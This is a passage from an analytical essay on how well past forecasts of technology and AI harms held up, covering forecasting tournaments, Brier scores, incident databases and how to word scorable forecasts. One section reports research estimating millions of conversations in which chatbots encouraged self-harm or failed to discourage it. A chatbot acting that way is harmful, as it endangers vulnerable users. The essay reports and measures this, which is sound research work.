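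In Kott and Perconti's sample, the 38 forecasts about information technology, such as sensors and cyberwarfare, averaged 0.87. The 43 about physical technology averaged 0.65, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 forecasts made in 1967 for the rest of the century. A panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication. Albright suggested that computing costs had fallen steadily over a long period, giving forecasters trends to follow. If he is right, software may be easier to predict, whether or not it spreads faster.

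A 2022 tournament gives better evidence on speed. Its participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with proven records in earlier forecasting contests), according to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had overestimated progress in physical technology. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 320,000 and the median expert 600,000.

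The need for physical machinery did not always delay AI's harms. The armies fighting in Ukraine adopted armed drones by the million within a few years, and automated driving killed people years before AI ran a documented hacking campaign, which requires only computers. The need for permission may slow adoption more than the need for machinery. Armies at war can ignore most civilian rules, while radiology software still has to meet insurers' requirements.

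### The cheapest tool that works

Criminals and propagandists have no reason to use AI if something cheaper works as well. A new technology should therefore stay rare among them until its price falls. Switching to it pays only if

(p₂ − p₁) × V > c₂ − c₁

where p₁ and c₁ are the old method's chance of success and cost, p₂ and c₂ are the new method's, and V is what success is worth. Suppose a misleadingly edited clip costs $50 and works 10% of the time, while a deepfake costs $2,000 and works 12% of the time. The deepfake is worth making only if success is worth more than $97,500. If the price of a deepfake falls to $60, that figure drops to $500.

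Political deepfakes were rare in the American elections of 2018 and 2020, when they took skill to make, but common in 2026. Russian drone pilots did not need autonomous weapons to hunt civilians in Kherson.

Ease alone does not explain which harms occurred or grew. Reported phishing losses barely rose in the two years after ChatGPT made the emails easy to write, and hobbyists made sexual deepfakes in 2017 even though crude photo editing was easier.

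This explanation risks being circular, because one can always claim afterwards that attackers used the cheapest tool. A proper test would record the tools' prices before counting the attacks.

### The arrival of general-purpose language models

In 2016 the most impressive AI systems recognised images, played games or controlled robots. Anyone who extended those trends would have expected AI to take over physical work early and writing or programming late. That expectation explains why Frey and Osborne thought software developers were safe, and why hardly anyone worried about conversations with chatbots. General-purpose language models reversed much of the expected order. Levermore also judged in 2023 that AI had progressed faster than researchers expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

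But the researchers had the order of the tasks partly right, since shuffling their predicted dates among the tasks gave a worse score. If the forecasts missed because nobody could foresee language models, people who had already seen them should have done much better. Participants in the 2022 tournament made their final forecasts that October, more than two years after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what AI later achieved.

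| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, these have Brier scores of about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, both far worse than answering 50% every time. Four questions are a small sample, and because these cover closely related abilities, one surprise can make all four forecasts wrong. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group were more accurate than a simple rule that current trends would continue. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters earned their reputation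 mostly on short-range political and economic questions.

Language models help explain why AI became able to do tasks in an unexpected order, but not why people who knew about these models still expected slow progress.

### Warnings that changed behaviour

Some forecasts may have missed because people heeded them. Vanston argues in *Better forecasts* that the best forecasts often never come true because decision-makers act to prevent what they describe. If this happened with AI, the harms that companies and governments tried to prevent should have turned out milder than harms that drew equally strong warnings but no action.

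Emotion recognition fits this explanation, since companies and the EU restricted it after researchers had attacked the science. Sexual deepfakes are an exception, because bans barely slowed them. California and Texas passed laws against political deepfakes, and if those laws kept such videos out of the 2020 election, other states should have had more of them. There is little sign that they did, but the comparison is rough because Facebook's and Twitter's rules applied in every state and may have limited the videos everywhere.

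This explanation also does not account for the largest misses. The World Economic Forum's respondents expected driverless cars by 2025, but nobody delayed the cars in response, and hospitals ignored Hinton's advice about radiologists.

### Vague wording and luck

The pattern might also be partly an illusion. Muehlhauser found that many old forecasts were too vague to mark. For example, a 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 didn't specify how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was precise enough to be marked wrong, since the actual level was about 370.

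Few of those forecasters gave probabilities either, which makes a simple success rate hard to interpret. A forecaster who is right half the time gets a Brier score of 0.25 if they always claim 50% confidence, and a much worse 0.41 if they always claim 90%.

Forecasters' track records are hard to judge without probabilities or a measure of difficulty, as a dispute over futurists' predictions shows. For Karnofsky's *The track record of futurists seems fine*, the research firm Arb searched 475 files of non-fiction by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for predictions, most of them looking at least 30 years ahead. Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35%. Karnofsky thought this respectable. The programmer Dan Luu examined futurists' predictions himself and thought their record quite bad, according to *Dan Luu futurist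 prediction methods and accuracy*. Being right half the time is impressive if the predictions were surprising, but poor if they were obvious, like Heinlein's correct prediction that there would be no time travel.

Luu writes in *Futurist predictions* that the worst forecasters applied one big idea to every subject and seldom examined their past mistakes.

Luck could explain some of the results for AI. Of the nine tasks from the 2016 survey with a clear verdict after ten years, three need a robot, and both failures were among those three. If the two failures had fallen at random, both would have been robot tasks one time in twelve (3 ÷ 36). Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to be too early as too late, which is what luck would produce.

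But luck alone would not explain why physical technology did worse in forecasts from 1967, the 1990s and 2022. Vague wording accounts for many of the verdicts of "cannot be scored", but not for misses like the World Economic Forum's forecast about driverless cars, which was clear and wrong by a factor of thousands.

### Forecasts of harms since 2022

Some forecasters now ask about harms directly, which avoids confusing what AI can do with what it does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026. Respondents estimated the probability that, by the end of 2050, AI would drive an event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters gave such an event at most a one-in-four chance by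 2031.

Metaculus users have been much gloomier, giving a 40% chance that an AI malfunction will kill 1,000 people or do $200 billion in damage before 2032. This is a higher probability for a far larger event with a narrower cause, so at least one of the groups must be badly wrong.

The Metaculus question *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) covered attacks before 2025 in which language models played an important part. The final forecast from 132 forecasters was 0.4%, and the answer was no. That gives a nearly perfect Brier score, which can mislead because little time was left for an attack by then. A forecast made when the question opened, 15 months earlier, would be a better test.

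Forecasts about many harms at once are harder to score. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. If each chance were exactly 10% and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If all 18 always occurred together, it would be 10%. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be strong evidence against the panel's estimates if the risks were independent, but hardly any if they always occurred together.

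### Incident databases

Scoring forecasts of harm requires a record of what happened. The two best-known collections rely mainly on news reports. Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database, while the OECD uses language models to sort news stories for its monitor. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found 1,460 incidents in the database and 9,218 in the OECD monitor. The OECD's total includes many duplicates, partly because its software may treat articles about the same event as separate incidents if they were published more than four days apart.

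Both collections still miss most harms. Someone has to notice the harm, connect it with AI, record it and report it. The report then has to reach the database and be accepted as relevant. If only half of the remaining cases passed each of these six steps, the database would include fewer than 2% of harms (0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016).

The cases that incident databases record aren't typical. Nearly all the articles in the AI Incident Database are in English, as Richards, Benn and Zilka note in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that 46.9% of the cases in another database, AIAAIC, came from the United States. Large companies are also overrepresented, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as dependency rarely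 produce a single event to report.

Changes in the number of reports over time are also hard to interpret, because public interest in AI leads to more reports, but journalists lose interest in failures that have become routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that growing under-reporting probably outweighs the extra attention.

Mengesha and colleagues tested how much a database can miss. They looked at conversations in which American users discussed suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching cases for 2024, both suicides. Using data from OpenAI and other sources, the researchers estimated that there were 2.4 million such conversations that year and 4 million in 2025. Both estimates are probably too high, because OpenAI measured how often its chatbot answered badly on conversations chosen for their difficulty.

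The trend is more reliable than the totals. All conversations about self-harm rose from roughly 4 million to 12 million, while those that went badly rose more slowly, so their share fell from about 60% to 33%. Conversations were becoming safer on average, even though the rising number of bad ones could suggest that chatbots were becoming more dangerous. The same method could not classify the trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams because the evidence was too poor.

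A database can therefore show the minimum number of times a harm has happened, but a low count doesn't show that the harm is rare. Forecasters should also define thresholds by deaths or dollar losses, which leave less room for disagreement than terms such as "serious harm". When two experts rated the severity of ten incidents for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), their agreement was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

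### Rewriting a forecast so that it can be scored

In February 2018, Brundage and colleagues predicted that AI would make existing threats, such as phishing, grow. A forecast that the FBI's figure for losses from email impersonation would at least double between 2017 and 2022 would have been a poor test of that claim, even though it included a date, a threshold and a data source. It would have come true easily, because losses rose from about $0.7 billion to $2.7 billion. But there is little evidence that AI caused much of the rise, and ChatGPT came out a month before the end of 2022.

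A better version has to separate AI's share from the general growth of crime. The FBI's new total for complaints involving AI, which made up about 4% of reported losses in 2025, allows this. A forecaster could now write:

There is a 60% chance that complaints the FBI classes as involving AI will account for at least 12% of all losses in its internet crime report for 2028. If the FBI stops publishing the figure or changes its definition, the forecast is void.

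The 60% is only an example, but the forecast needs a probability to have a Brier score. Using a share instead of a sum of money allows for growth in other kinds of cybercrime. The median expert in the 2026 survey expected total losses in 2028 of $35 billion if AI progresses slowly and $50 billion if it progresses rapidly, so 12% would be $4.2 billion to $6 billion. Scorers should also compare the result with a simple forecast that the share will stay at 4%.

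A forecast's outcome can depend on the exact wording of the question. The same survey asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models.

The FBI's figure depends partly on victims recognising AI, so the share could rise without any increase in fraud if more people learn to suspect a cloned voice, or fall while the fraud gets worse if the clones become more convincing. Checking a random sample of complaints against recordings and messages would help, though it would cost more.

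Some claims have no suitable statistic. For example, no agency counts autonomous weapons on the black market. A forecaster can instead name a person to decide whether the claim came true. The organisers of the 2022 tournament did this when they asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists.
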